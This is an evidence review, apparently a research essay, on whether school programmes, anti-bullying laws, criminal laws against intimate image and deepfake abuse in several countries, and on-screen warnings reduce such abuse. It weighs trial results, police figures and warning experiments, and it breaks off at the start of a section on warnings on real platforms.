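Still, the falls in sexual violence are consistent across victims and offenders. Pupils' attitudes to abusive behaviour hardly changed, and none of the three versions changed them significantly. Cyberbullying courses also seem to reduce the behaviour without changing attitudes much, so schools may not need to change pupils' minds to improve their behaviour. Having a teacher nearby, for example, may deter a boy from abusing a girl even if his attitude to her stays the same.

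Adding lessons to the building measures made no consistent difference. Straight after the programme, pupils in schools that did both were less likely to suffer sexual violence from a peer than pupils in schools with building measures only. Six months later, pupils in the building-only schools fared better on sexual violence from dating partners. The best argument for including the lessons is that schools that did both showed none of the unwanted increases. According to Taylor and colleagues, they were also the only group whose pupils knew more about the law and sources of help. However, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, reports no significant gain in knowledge from the same trial.

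Lessons alone may still work. Only six schools had lessons alone, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit like that of the cyberbullying courses. In an earlier trial near Cleveland, some of the same researchers found that lessons alone reduced the peer violence pupils reported. The New York lessons drew on the Cleveland ones, but different staff taught them, in a much larger and more diverse school system.

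In *Assessing different levels and dosages of the Shifting Boundaries intervention*, Taylor, Mumford and colleagues (2015) set out to run a trial similar to the New York one and recruited 23 schools. That was too few to keep an untreated group, so they could compare only larger and smaller amounts of the programme. Giving it to two or three year groups, or to the same pupils two years running, was mostly no better than giving it once to the youngest year group. A year later, pupils in schools that covered more year groups reported less sexual harassment but also admitted to more sexual violence against peers. By then the comparison included 13 schools, and only three of those had given the programme once to a single year group.

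*Shifting Boundaries* has one good trial behind it, and CrimeSolutions rates it "Promising" on that basis, but it rates dating violence programmes as a whole ineffective at reducing victimisation. Most of those programmes consist of classroom lessons, so supervision may explain why *Shifting Boundaries* did better. Its result could also be due to chance, and finding out would require another trial with an untreated group.

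### Supervision and phones

Hot-spot mapping depends on abuse happening in particular places where adults can go, such as stairwells, but abuse by phone isn't tied to a place. *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws* (Dasgupta, 2016) lists other reasons why online bullying is harder to supervise. The bully can stay anonymous and need not be near the victim, much of the bullying happens outside school, and many parents don't know enough about the technology to follow what their children do with it. Schools can ban phones, but the bans don't cover what students do elsewhere.

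In the trial's discussion groups, pupils in the programme said they noticed less physical violence and harassment but not much change in verbal harassment. Abuse by phone consists of words and pictures, so it is closer to verbal harassment, which hints that the programme may have done less to reduce it. The harassment questionnaire did ask whether anyone had shown or passed round sexual pictures or messages about the pupil. But the researchers added together the answers to its many questions, so the published results can't show whether this abuse fell.

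Parts of the programme could carry over to online abuse. Classmates do much of the bullying online, and a quarrel that begins at school can continue by phone that evening. Supervision that prevents the quarrel may also prevent the messages, which may be why general anti-bullying programmes seem to reduce cyberbullying. A stay-away order could also cover messages and pictures. In one respect it might be easier to enforce online, because a victim can show the headteacher a message but usually has no record of a spoken remark. That still depends on the victim coming forward. A girl whose nude picture is circulating may have to show it to a teacher to get help. That is much harder than reporting an insult, and posters are unlikely to make it easy.

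### Which parts of a programme matter

A trial of one programme can't show which measures work in general, so researchers have also compared many programmes. The largest collection, *Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021), covers 100 evaluations of programmes against face-to-face bullying. On average, the programmes cut bullying by 18% to 19% and victimisation by 15% to 16%. The results varied far more than chance would produce. Gaffney and colleagues could not fully explain why, and they called for a comparison of individual components.

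Farrington and Ttofi made such a comparison in an earlier edition of the review, which covered fewer programmes. More intensive programmes had larger effects, as did those with parent meetings, firm discipline and better playground supervision. Work with peers, such as mediation by fellow pupils, was associated with more victimisation. This fits the New York result fairly well, since discipline and supervision were again linked to better outcomes.

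The agreement is weak evidence, though, because nobody assigned the components by lot. 

A school that improves its playground supervision often takes bullying seriously in other ways, so researchers may credit supervision with the effects of an energetic headteacher. If most programmes with firm discipline also run for two years, researchers can't separate the effect of discipline from that of duration. Gaffney and colleagues found the largest effects in studies that compared one year's pupils with pupils who had been the same age in the same school before the programme, so supervision would also look more effective than it is if researchers tested it mostly in that way.

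### Laws that oblige schools to act

American states have in effect tried the combined approach on a very large scale. Every state now has an anti-bullying law. Louisiana's came into force first, in 2001, and Montana's last, in 2015. These laws differ from criminal statutes because the main duty falls on the school district, which must adopt a policy and apply it. Muratori and Sabia (2020), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors*, describe what the states typically require:

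- a clear definition of bullying
- a procedure for investigating incidents
- written records of each incident and its outcome
- sanctions for pupils who bully
- training for teachers, other staff and parents

The laws are meant to deter bullies by making detection and punishment more likely, and to change norms so that other pupils think less of those who bully. How much they achieve depends on the schools, and a district could comply by writing a policy and never using it.

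Most studies of these laws use the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asks American high school pupils about their health and safety every two years. Researchers then use difference-in-differences to compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not.

Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers*, found that the suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13% to 16% after states adopted anti-bullying laws. They also found less bullying, depression and suicidal thinking, with the largest effects among girls and among teenagers who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning.

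In *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality*, Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia (2024) studied whether anti-bullying laws helped overweight and obese teenagers, whom bullies often target. Among these pupils, the share who had seriously considered suicide fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 6%, and the share whose suicide attempt needed medical treatment fell by 0.6 points, or 19%. The researchers found no significant change among pupils of healthy weight. The laws narrowed the gap in suicidality most for obese girls. Cyberbullying of overweight and obese girls also fell by 12%, according to a summary by UMass Amherst, Gyawali's university.

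These effects are surprisingly large compared with the fall in bullying. Churchill and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced school bullying of overweight and obese pupils by 1.2 percentage points. *Does cyberbullying impact youth suicidal behaviors?* (Nikolaou, 2017) estimates that being cyberbullied makes a pupil 14.5 points more likely to have suicidal thoughts. If school bullying does similar damage, 1.2 fewer victims per 100 pupils should mean about 0.2 fewer with suicidal thoughts, but Churchill and colleagues found 1.1 fewer. The laws may have made bullying milder for pupils who still suffered it, which a yes-or-no question would miss. They may also have helped in other ways, since teachers who watch for bullying might notice a pupil in distress. Or the estimates may be too high.

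### Did behaviour change, or only the answers?

An anti-bullying law, like a course, could change pupils' survey answers without changing what happens to them. Deaths don't depend on pupils' answers, so the fall in girls' suicides is the hardest result to explain as a change in reporting, but it is weaker evidence that bullying fell. In an earlier conference paper, *The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides*, the researchers point out that the laws may encourage victims to confide in teachers, parents or friends. That could save lives even if the bullying continued as before.

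Muratori and Sabia estimate that the laws cut the share of pupils who reported being bullied at school by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 19%. If the laws also taught pupils to recognise bullying, more victims would have said they were bullied, and the true fall would be larger. Because this bias only raises victims' reports, a fall in reported victimisation is generally more believable than a rise.

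There are two other reasons for caution. The survey began asking about bullying at school in 2009, when 31 states already had a law, so the estimate depends on the states that passed one later. In the last survey before a state passed its law, reported bullying was already 1.4 to 2.4 points lower than one would expect from the other states. That gap is not statistically significant, but it is as large as the effect that Muratori and Sabia attribute to the laws. It grew to between 4 and 4.8 points in later surveys, which suggests that the laws had some effect, though perhaps on top of a decline that had already begun.

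Muratori and Sabia mainly asked whether the laws also reduced risky behaviour, since earlier research had linked bullying to drinking, smoking and drug use. Using answers from almost 1.5 million pupils, they found little change in binge drinking, smoking, cannabis use, unprotected sex or weight for the average teenager. The exception was that binge drinking fell among gay, lesbian, bisexual and questioning pupils. The lack of change for the average teenager is only weak evidence against the laws. If two pupils in 100 escape bullying, and only some of those would have started drinking because they were bullied, the effect on drinking among all pupils will be too small to see.

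Dasgupta's results are a more direct challenge. He studied the cyberbullying provisions that states added to their laws from 2006 onwards, and found that pupils were then 2.3 points more likely to report being bullied at school. This effect is about the same size as Muratori and Sabia's, but in the opposite direction. More pupils also reported threats with a weapon, and more felt unsafe going to school.

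Dasgupta's preferred explanation is that the laws made victims more willing to speak up. He reasons that a real increase in violence should have harmed pupils' mental health and schoolwork, but sadness and suicidal thoughts did not change and grades rose slightly. This is reasonable, but it explains the weapon threats poorly, because pupils don't need a new law to recognise that someone has threatened them with a knife.

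The method may be a better explanation. The rise in reported bullying appeared only after Dasgupta had added his fullest sets of controls. The last of these allowed each state its own steady trend, but he had bullying data from only three surveys, in 2009, 2011 and 2013, which makes it hard to tell a trend from an effect. Muratori and Sabia also warn that such trends can hide how a law's effect develops over time. Dasgupta found a rise in answers to the survey's separate question on electronic bullying too, but he could compare the nine states that had just acted only with Alaska and Montana. He treats that result with caution and concedes that his data can't show whether the laws deter cyberbullying.

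Another possibility, which Muratori and Sabia raise, is that the laws push bullies off school premises or onto their phones. The survey question covers only bullying on school property, so the school figures would then improve while victims were no better off. The fall in cyberbullying among overweight and obese girls suggests that this did not happen to them, but testing it properly would require a study of online abuse among all pupils.

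### Laws that cover conduct outside school

*The Impact of Cyberbullying Laws on Student Cyberbullying By Sexual Minority Status* (Baidoo, Alvarez and Hawkins, 2026) comes closest to such a study, though it is so far only a conference abstract. It uses answers from 911,086 high school pupils in 44 states between 2011 and 2021. By 2021, 17 states had laws that covered cyberbullying, 25 had laws that also covered off-campus behaviour, and two had neither. Pupils were about one percentage point less likely to report cyberbullying where the law did not reach off campus, and about two points less likely where it did. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero.

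Nearly all the benefit of the off-campus laws seems to have gone to sexual minority pupils, who were 10 percentage points less likely to report cyberbullying under them. The researchers found no effect on other pupils. These figures are consistent, because if a fifth of pupils belong to a sexual minority, a 10-point fall among them alone would lower the overall rate by two points.

Ten points is still a very large effect. About 15% of all high school pupils report cyberbullying, so even if the rate among sexual minority pupils were twice that, the laws would have cut it by a third. Some of the fall could come from a change in who belongs to the group. If a law makes a school feel safer, more pupils may be willing to identify as gay or bisexual on a questionnaire, and those who had kept it to themselves have probably suffered less abuse for it. The group's average would then fall even if nobody's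 treatment improved. Churchill and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own study and found that the laws had not changed pupils' weight. Baidoo and colleagues mention no such check in their abstract.

Dasgupta found no significant effect of off-campus provisions, but his outcomes mostly concerned violence at school, which such provisions are unlikely to affect. Other evidence suggests that a law's content matters. The Williams Institute's *Sexual Orientation Enumeration in State Antibullying Statutes in the United States* (2019) links laws that explicitly protect pupils on grounds of sexual orientation with fewer suicide attempts among all young people. States with such laws may also be more tolerant, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

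For intimate images, the off-campus provision is probably the most important part of these laws. A boy is likely to forward a girl's picture from home, and in a state whose law covers only conduct at school, the headteacher may doubt whether the school can punish him. But the studies of these laws measure cyberbullying as a whole, so none shows whether fewer pupils forwarded such pictures where schools could punish off-campus conduct.

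## Did making intimate image abuse a crime reduce it?

Nobody seems to have measured whether making intimate image abuse a crime reduced it. Police and court records show that the offences seldom lead to punishment. In England and Wales, a person who shares an intimate image without consent probably has less than a one in a hundred chance of being convicted. South Korea has a harsher law and arrests thousands of suspects a year. Sexual deepfake offences recorded by its police fell by about a quarter between 2025 and 2026, which is encouraging, but several things besides the law could explain the fall.

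### From revenge to consent

Unlike the anti-bullying laws, intimate image offences apply directly to the person who shares the picture. From 2013 to 2020, 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam passed criminal statutes, according to *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape* (2020). The remaining states followed, ending with South Carolina in 2025. Congress passed its first law on the subject in March 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States*. That law let victims sue, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made publishing such images a federal crime.

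Many of the state laws required prosecutors to prove that the offender meant to harass or harm the victim, as the phrase "revenge porn" implies. *Revenge Porn*, a content analysis of the state statutes, found that much of the legislation did not match how people commit the abuse.

England and Wales began in the same way, making it an offence from 2015 to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with the intention of causing distress. The Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform there, points out in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) that this did not cover a man who sold his girlfriend's pictures or passed them round for a laugh. The offence also excluded pictures altered to look sexual, even if someone shared them to hurt the person shown.

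Laws that require proof of intent to cause distress can be hard to apply. *Seeking Justice and Redress for Victim-Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Rackley, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) describes a British woman who said her boyfriend had shared her pictures as part of a "laddish lifestyle" in which men compared how many girls they had slept with. He wanted to impress his friends, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that he wanted to distress her.

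In 2021, Parliament also made it a crime to threaten to share an intimate image. Since 31 January 2024, under the Online Safety Act 2023, sharing an intimate image without consent has been enough for a conviction, unless the sharer reasonably believed there was consent. Intending to cause distress makes the offence more serious. The law also covers altered images, and Parliament has since made it a crime to create them. Several Australian states had already made sharing a crime without requiring proof of an intention to harm, including New South Wales in 2017 and Western Australia in 2019.

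Until autumn 2024, South Korea punished people for making sexual deepfakes only if they intended to distribute them. It then dropped that requirement and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such material, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Each time lawmakers widen the offence, the police figures become harder to interpret. When sharing an intimate image as a joke becomes a crime, recorded crime rises even if nobody behaves differently.

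### Two ways a law could change behaviour

A law can deter people or change what they regard as wrong. Research on other crimes generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, the legal scholars McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue that a law against making these deepfakes can shift attitudes, and that leaving the practice legal suggests society accepts it. The argument applies equally to sharing real pictures. It also fits with the Internet Matters discussions, in which boys wanted plain information about the law.

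A law can change attitudes only if people know about it, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, campaigned for the 2021 law against threatening to share intimate images. In Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, published on the law's fifth anniversary, Refuge describes officers who told threatened women that police could act only after the images had been shared. If some officers did not know what the law covered, many of the people it was meant to influence probably didn't either.

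South Korean police have given conflicting accounts of how well people understand that deepfake offences are serious crimes. In June 2026 the national police partly attributed a fall in these offences to firm public awareness that the crime always brings punishment (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). Two months later Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime investigation team in Seoul, said that many young suspects had not realised it was a serious offence (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). Suspects have a reason to plead ignorance, and police meet only people the law did not deter. Even so, Cho's account suggests that some young people still did not know the offence was serious almost two years after a national scandal and a much-publicised law.

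Making intimate image abuse a crime can also help without deterring people or changing their attitudes, because regulators can then require companies to deal with illegal images. The Online Safety Act lists sharing and threatening to share intimate images as "priority offences", so platforms must take active steps against them whether or not the police catch the person responsible.

### From report to charge in England and Wales

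Refuge asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales what had happened to the intimate image offences they recorded between July 2021 and February 2026. Twenty-five forces, which had recorded 21,905 offences, gave a usable breakdown of outcomes. London's Metropolitan Police, the largest force, did not.

| Outcome | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police charged or summonsed a suspect | 1,047 | 4.8% |
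| Police identified a suspect, but the victim withdrew or could not support the case | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Police identified a suspect and the victim supported the case, but the evidence fell short | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Everything else | 8,593 | 39.2% |

The last row presumably includes cases with no suspect and cases still open. The other three rows show that police had a suspect in at least 61% of cases, which makes sense because the offender is so often a current or former partner. Most cases that fail do so after police have identified a suspect.

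Refuge's advisers say some victims withdraw because they dread several officers viewing the pictures or fear that the man will retaliate. Others withdraw after having to tell their story repeatedly, or after an officer tells them they should not have shared the images. The evidence often fails because the pictures are on the man's phone and not the victim's. Some forces invite the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gives him time to delete them. Police have also taken the victim's phone for evidence, or returned the offender's without wiping it.

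Recorded offences in the 25 forces rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges went from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. Some of the latest cases may still lead to a charge, so the fall could be smaller than it looks. Refuge's percentages imply that recorded offences hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, then jumped by 26% in the first full year after the broader offence came into force. This timing suggests that the rise came more from the law and the way police record crime than from a sudden increase in abuse. Recorded threats rose by 344% in the 11 forces that could count them, but forces did not have to record threats separately until January 2024.

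Older figures are much the same. The Law Commission cites figures from 34 police forces, which received at least 28,201 reports between April 2015 and December 2021 and charged or summonsed a suspect in 6.2% of them. The number of defendants taken to court for the 2015 offence fell from 294 in 2017 to 167 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then rose to 221 in 2021.

### What an offender risks

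These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk an offender runs. Suppose that offenders share intimate pictures of 1,000 people without their consent.

1. In an earlier survey of sextortion victims, 16% had gone to the police. At that rate, the police hear about 160 of the 1,000 cases.
2. They bring a charge in 4.8% of those, which is about eight cases.
3. In 2021 magistrates convicted 162 of 221 defendants and sent another 38 to the Crown Court for trial. If half of those 38 were also found guilty, the conviction rate is 82%, which leaves about six convictions.
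4. The Law Commission assumes in its costings that 30% of those convicted go to prison, so about two offenders do.

The chance of conviction is therefore about 0.6%, or one in 160. The Law Commission also assumes prison sentences of 6 to 24 months for the more serious offences, with half of that served in custody. On that basis, an offence leads to an average of 4 to 17 hours in prison, so doubling every sentence would add less than a day per offence.

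The 16% reporting rate is the least certain figure, because victims of an ex-partner may be more willing to report than victims of sextortion. But even if half of all victims went to the police, an offender's risk of conviction would be only about 2%. Charging more suspects would raise the risk somewhat. Cheshire's police charged someone in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.0% in Devon and Cornwall and one case in 112 in Dyfed-Powys. If every force matched Cheshire and reporting stayed at 16%, the risk would rise to about one in 75.

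Even if he is never convicted, an offender can lose his phone for months after a police visit, and perhaps his job. He also acts on the risk he perceives, which may be much higher than the real one. Publicity about a new law could therefore deter people for a while, until they notice that nothing happened to a friend who broke it.

### South Korea's harsher law

South Korea is the best available test of whether a severe law works, although it toughened its law and stepped up its policing at almost the same time. In August 2024 news broke of chat rooms where members shared AI-made sexual images of people they knew, and police launched a crackdown at the end of the month. The new law took effect in October. Even viewing a sexual deepfake is now punishable, as a senior officer warned in Asia Today's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*.

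The police have published their figures for different periods, so the easiest way to compare them is as a daily average.

| Period | Deepfake sex offences per day |
|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 0.5 |
| January to late August 2024, before the crackdown | 1.9 |
| Late August to November 2024 | 7.0 |
| January to October 2025 | 5.3 |
| January to October 2026 | 3.9 |

The first row comes from The Star's *Police* (2024) and the next two from Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The last two are based on the totals of 1,603 and 1,176 offences in 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*. The earlier rows count reports and the later ones count recorded offences, so small differences between them mean little.

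Most of the jump in late 2024 must come from increased reporting, since abuse could hardly have quadrupled within days of the police announcing a crackdown. Victims had just learned from the news that such chat rooms existed and that the police would listen. The jump also came before the law. Police received 921 reports between January and 14 October 2024, 476 of them in the seven weeks after the crackdown started (The Phnom Penh Post, *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*). Reports reached 17.57 a day at one point, then slowed, which police attributed to their arrests (Asia Business Daily, *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*). But a backlog of victims coming forward all at once would produce the same spike and decline.

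The fall of about a quarter between 2025 and 2026 is more interesting, because police were looking harder. They opened 879 undercover investigations during the 2026 crackdown, about 243% more than a year earlier, after a change in the law let them work undercover in cases with adult victims. More searching should turn up more offences, so a lack of police effort probably doesn't explain the fall. The police credit harsher punishment and a government-wide response.

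They may be partly right, but the other evidence is mixed. The police count of deepfake offences for the whole crackdown year also fell by about a quarter, from 1,553 to 1,168. The full-year figure is slightly lower than the count for the ten months inside it, so the police must be counting the two differently. But the total for all online sexual offences hardly changed, from 4,413 to 4,411, so other offences, such as illegal filming, rose by about as much as deepfakes fell. Some offenders may have switched to other kinds of abuse, or police may have recorded more fake images of children as child sexual abuse material.

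Meanwhile, the national media regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review by August 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). This is consistent with the police figures, because one offender can make hundreds of videos and the regulator also deals with material on foreign sites that no Korean victim has reported. But it makes it hard to claim that there is less of this material. Victims may also be reporting less often because attention has faded since 2024. Without a yearly survey of victims, or a comparison with a similar country that has no such law, nobody can tell how much of the fall is real.

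If the law did help, the ban on buying and possessing may have done more than the longer sentences. Police arrested a man in his twenties who had offered on social media to turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual videos. They then arrested 112 customers who had sent him pictures of their victims. When a seller keeps records, one arrest can expose all his buyers, which raises their chance of getting caught.

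Korean police made arrests in about three quarters of the online sexual offences reported in each of the last two crackdown years. In England, about 61% of cases had a known suspect. The gap is smaller than a comparison with the English charge rate would suggest, because the Korean figures count arrests, not charges. An obvious obstacle is that messaging services and platforms abroad answered only 58% of the 26,697 requests for data from Korean police.

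### The missing study

Laws against intimate image abuse spread across 46 American states in seven years, which gave researchers a good opportunity to test whether the laws reduced it, using difference-in-differences as they had for anti-bullying laws. There is no known study of this kind, and Evans and colleagues found very few studies of any policy change against this kind of abuse.

The main obstacle is probably that no survey has asked large samples in every state the same question about intimate images year after year. If 5% of adults suffer the abuse in a year and a law cuts that to 4.5%, researchers would need to survey about 28,000 people before the law and another 28,000 after it to have a good chance of detecting the fall. Researchers in England could run a cheaper test by asking people in areas with high and low charge rates the same questions. If the law works through fear of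 punishment, abuse should be rarer in Cheshire than in Devon and Cornwall.

Governments have mostly assumed, without evidence, that criminalising intimate image abuse reduces it. The Law Commission expected its proposed offences to deter people but did not estimate how many. As an illustration only, it calculated that a 1% fall in reports would spare 96 people emotional distress, a benefit it valued at over £400,000 a year. It put the cost of the new offences at about £3.1 million a year.

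By the same arithmetic, the offences would pay for themselves if they prevented about 750 cases a year, or roughly 8% of the 9,630 reports that the Law Commission expected. But most victims never report. If only 16% do, there are about 60,000 victims a year, and preventing just over 1% of cases would be enough. A survey could not detect a reduction that small. The lack of evidence for deterrence is therefore a weak argument against the offences, although it is a good reason to doubt claims that they have cut abuse substantially.

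### The case for the offences and the case against

Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, two American law professors, made an influential case for criminal laws in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014). They argued that suing the offender is a poor remedy because many victims can't afford a lawsuit and offenders often have no money to pay damages. Rackley and colleagues, who interviewed 75 victims in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, support the case by showing how serious the harm is. Many victims described it as unending because the pictures could resurface at any time, and some had cut themselves off from friends, family and social media. Harm that serious deserves punishment even if punishment doesn't prevent further abuse, and many supporters of these laws would defend them on that ground alone.

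Critics say that in practice the laws promise more than they deliver. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Legislation Combating Digital Non-consensual Sexually Explicit Image Distribution* (Cole and Cole, 2022), a study of American court cases, reports research suggesting that existing legislation has not helped victims pursue offenders. Refuge's support team has not helped any woman whose abuser was convicted of threatening to share intimate images, although women have reported such threats to the police. Supporters answer that this is an argument for better policing, and the gap between Cheshire and Dyfed-Powys suggests that some forces could do much better. But rare enforcement may also weaken the message the law was meant to send, because when a report leads to nothing, both the victim and the abuser learn that the authorities don't take the abuse seriously.

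These laws can also send a narrower message than their supporters intend. Gilden (2023) argues in *The Queer Limits of Revenge Porn* that limits in American statutes, and in how courts read them, undermine the laws' practical and symbolic value for queer people.

The main objection in the United States was that these laws restricted free speech. *Gendered Public Support for Criminalizing “Revenge Porn”* (Lageson et al., 2018) notes that First Amendment advocates challenged several of the new laws, including Arizona's, which booksellers took to court. Arizona then rewrote its law to require an intention to harm. This protects a publisher who prints a newsworthy photograph, but it also protects a boyfriend who shares intimate images to impress his friends.

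The Law Commission recommended a more precise offence based on consent, with a defence of reasonable excuse and specific exceptions, such as pictures of a streaker at a football match or images the person had already agreed to publish. American courts have also been more receptive to these laws than critics expected. Four state attorneys general successfully defended their laws against constitutional challenges within four years, according to NAAG, the attorneys general's national association. McGlynn and Toparlak add that the abuse itself silences people, since women who fear it withdraw from public life online.

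The hardest objection concerns children. Teenagers made up 81% of deepfake suspects in South Korea in 2024, nearly 62% in the year to October 2025, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025), and 59% in the latest crackdown. The share may have fallen because warnings reached schools, or only because police pursued more adult buyers and sellers. In July 2026, police near Seoul sent four boys aged 14 or older to prosecutors, and four who were too young for criminal punishment to juvenile court, for making sexual deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school, 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports.

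A criminal record at 15 is a severe punishment for something that, according to Cho, many suspects treated as entertainment to share with friends. But the ten girls deserve a stronger response than a lecture to the boys. Juvenile courts are a reasonable compromise, since they can impose supervision or treatment and keep the case confidential. For children, though, school discipline probably deters better than criminal law, because a headteacher can act within days and is much more likely to act at all. Criminal law has another drawback in England, where a 15-year-old girl who sends a nude picture of herself has technically committed an offence too, so she may hesitate to go to the police about the boy who passed it on.

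### Australia's civil route

Many victims want the pictures gone more than they want a trial. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *State Revenge Porn Policy* that criminal liability alone does nothing to remove the pictures, and calls for removal and a right to sue. Rackley and colleagues regard law reform as essential but insufficient. They want a dedicated online safety organisation, funded by government and industry, that victims can turn to whether or not they involve the police.

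Australia has had a civil scheme for intimate image abuse since 2018. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, takes complaints directly from victims. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, it can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an image to take it down within 24 hours. It can also give that person a formal warning or ask the Federal Court to impose a fine, which can exceed A$100,000 for each breach. The regulator has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal court, and does not have to show that anyone meant to cause distress.

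This route avoids some of the problems that cause English cases to fail. An order to a platform doesn't require seizing the offender's phone or even knowing who he is. A woman who would withdraw from a prosecution because she fears her ex-partner may still be willing to ask for a picture to be taken down. This route also suits teenage offenders better, since a warning or an order to delete leaves no criminal record.

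Australia's scheme probably deters people no more than the criminal law does. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of well-known Australian women, almost two years after the regulator began the case. Few offenders will face a penalty that large, and a fine does little to deter someone with no money. No study seems to have tested whether image-based abuse became less common in Australia after the scheme began.

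## Do warnings shown at the moment of misuse stop people?

A criminal offence can deter only people who know about it and think of it in time. An on-screen warning, shown when someone searches for illegal images or is about to upload a picture, deals with both problems. In experiments with fake websites, warnings cut the share of men who went on to a dubious pornography site by between a quarter and a half. On real platforms, warnings about child sexual abuse material seem to have a smaller effect, and nobody has measured what people do after they leave the platform. No published trial seems to have tested a warning on people who search for sexual deepfakes or ask an AI tool to undress someone in a photo.

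### How a warning works

Warnings are partly norm change and partly access restriction. Like a lesson, a warning states the law or describes the harm, but in a sentence or two and only to people who seem about to break the law. It also interrupts them briefly, though they can usually click past it or go elsewhere, and it suggests that someone is watching. Criminologists call this approach situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances of an act rather than the person. Warnings should work best on people who act on impulse or out of curiosity, because they are the least committed to continuing.

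Large platforms usually combine warnings with blocking. When someone searches for child sexual abuse material, Google shows a warning and also filters the results. Steel (2015) found that such searches fell by about 67% in a year after Google and Microsoft's Bing combined the two measures, but his data could not separate the effect of the message from that of the filter. People may have stopped searching because they found nothing, regardless of the warning.

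### Experiments with fake websites

Australian researchers built their own websites to isolate the effect of a warning message. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a men's fitness site that the researchers advertised on social media to young Australian men. The site carried real adverts and a fake one for a pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded his own sexual picture of a woman. Over seven months, 528 visitors clicked on the fake advert.

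A computer randomly assigned each man to go straight to the pornography site's first page or to see one of two warnings first. Both warnings filled the screen, carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator and stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One also included a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and then being arrested.

| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
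|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the site's first page | 96 (94%) | 98 (55%) | 117 (47%) |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

Taken together, the two warnings reduced the share of men who tried to enter from 60% to 40%. Because the groups were small, the true reduction could be between about 9 and 31 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The animation made no significant difference, perhaps because a full-screen warning already had the men's attention.

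The middle row of the table shows how easily a platform could overstate its success by counting everyone who left at its warning page. About half of the warned men left there, but 40% of the men who saw no warning also gave up. Many of those who left at the warning would have left a few seconds later anyway, so the warning stopped about one man in five.

The men did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers, which is an advantage over the questionnaires that schools rely on. But the researchers measured only whether a man clicked "enter", after which the site claimed to be down for maintenance. Nobody uploaded anything, and some of the men may have wanted free pornography and had no picture to upload.

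The warning also mentioned only images of people who look under 18, while the site asked for pictures of women. A man with a nude photo of his 25-year-old ex-girlfriend could have concluded that it did not apply to him. Prichard and his colleagues think the warning made men worry that the whole site might be illegal, and they expect a message about the law on adult images to work better. It might instead work worse, because men may feel less stigma and fear of the police over pictures of an ex-girlfriend than over sexual images of children.

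The same team also ran experiments with a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, which presents its performers as only just adults. It stood in for child sexual abuse material, which the researchers could not lawfully or ethically advertise. In the first of these experiments, 73% of men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or the criminal law.

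A later study of 474 men, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), found that three quarters of those who saw no warning went on, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. A deterrent message worked best, but therapeutic messages, which pointed men towards anonymous help, also worked. Adding a picture to the therapeutic message did not improve it.

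These two experiments may well have used the same comparison group. In both, the group without a warning had exactly 100 men, and the odds ratios in the later paper imply that 73% of them continued, the same figure as in the earlier paper. If the group was the same, and those men happened to be unusually determined to continue, both experiments would exaggerate the effect of the warnings. The upload experiment recruited its own comparison group and found a smaller effect.

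None of these experiments could include anyone under 18, although boys of 14 to 17 are among those schools and police most want to reach. Prichard and his colleagues cite a 2011 thesis in which teenagers rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did. That warning concerned legal pornography, so the teenagers had some reason not to believe it. A warning that plainly states an actual law should be more credible, but nobody has tested one on teenagers in this kind of experiment.

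### Warnings on real platforms

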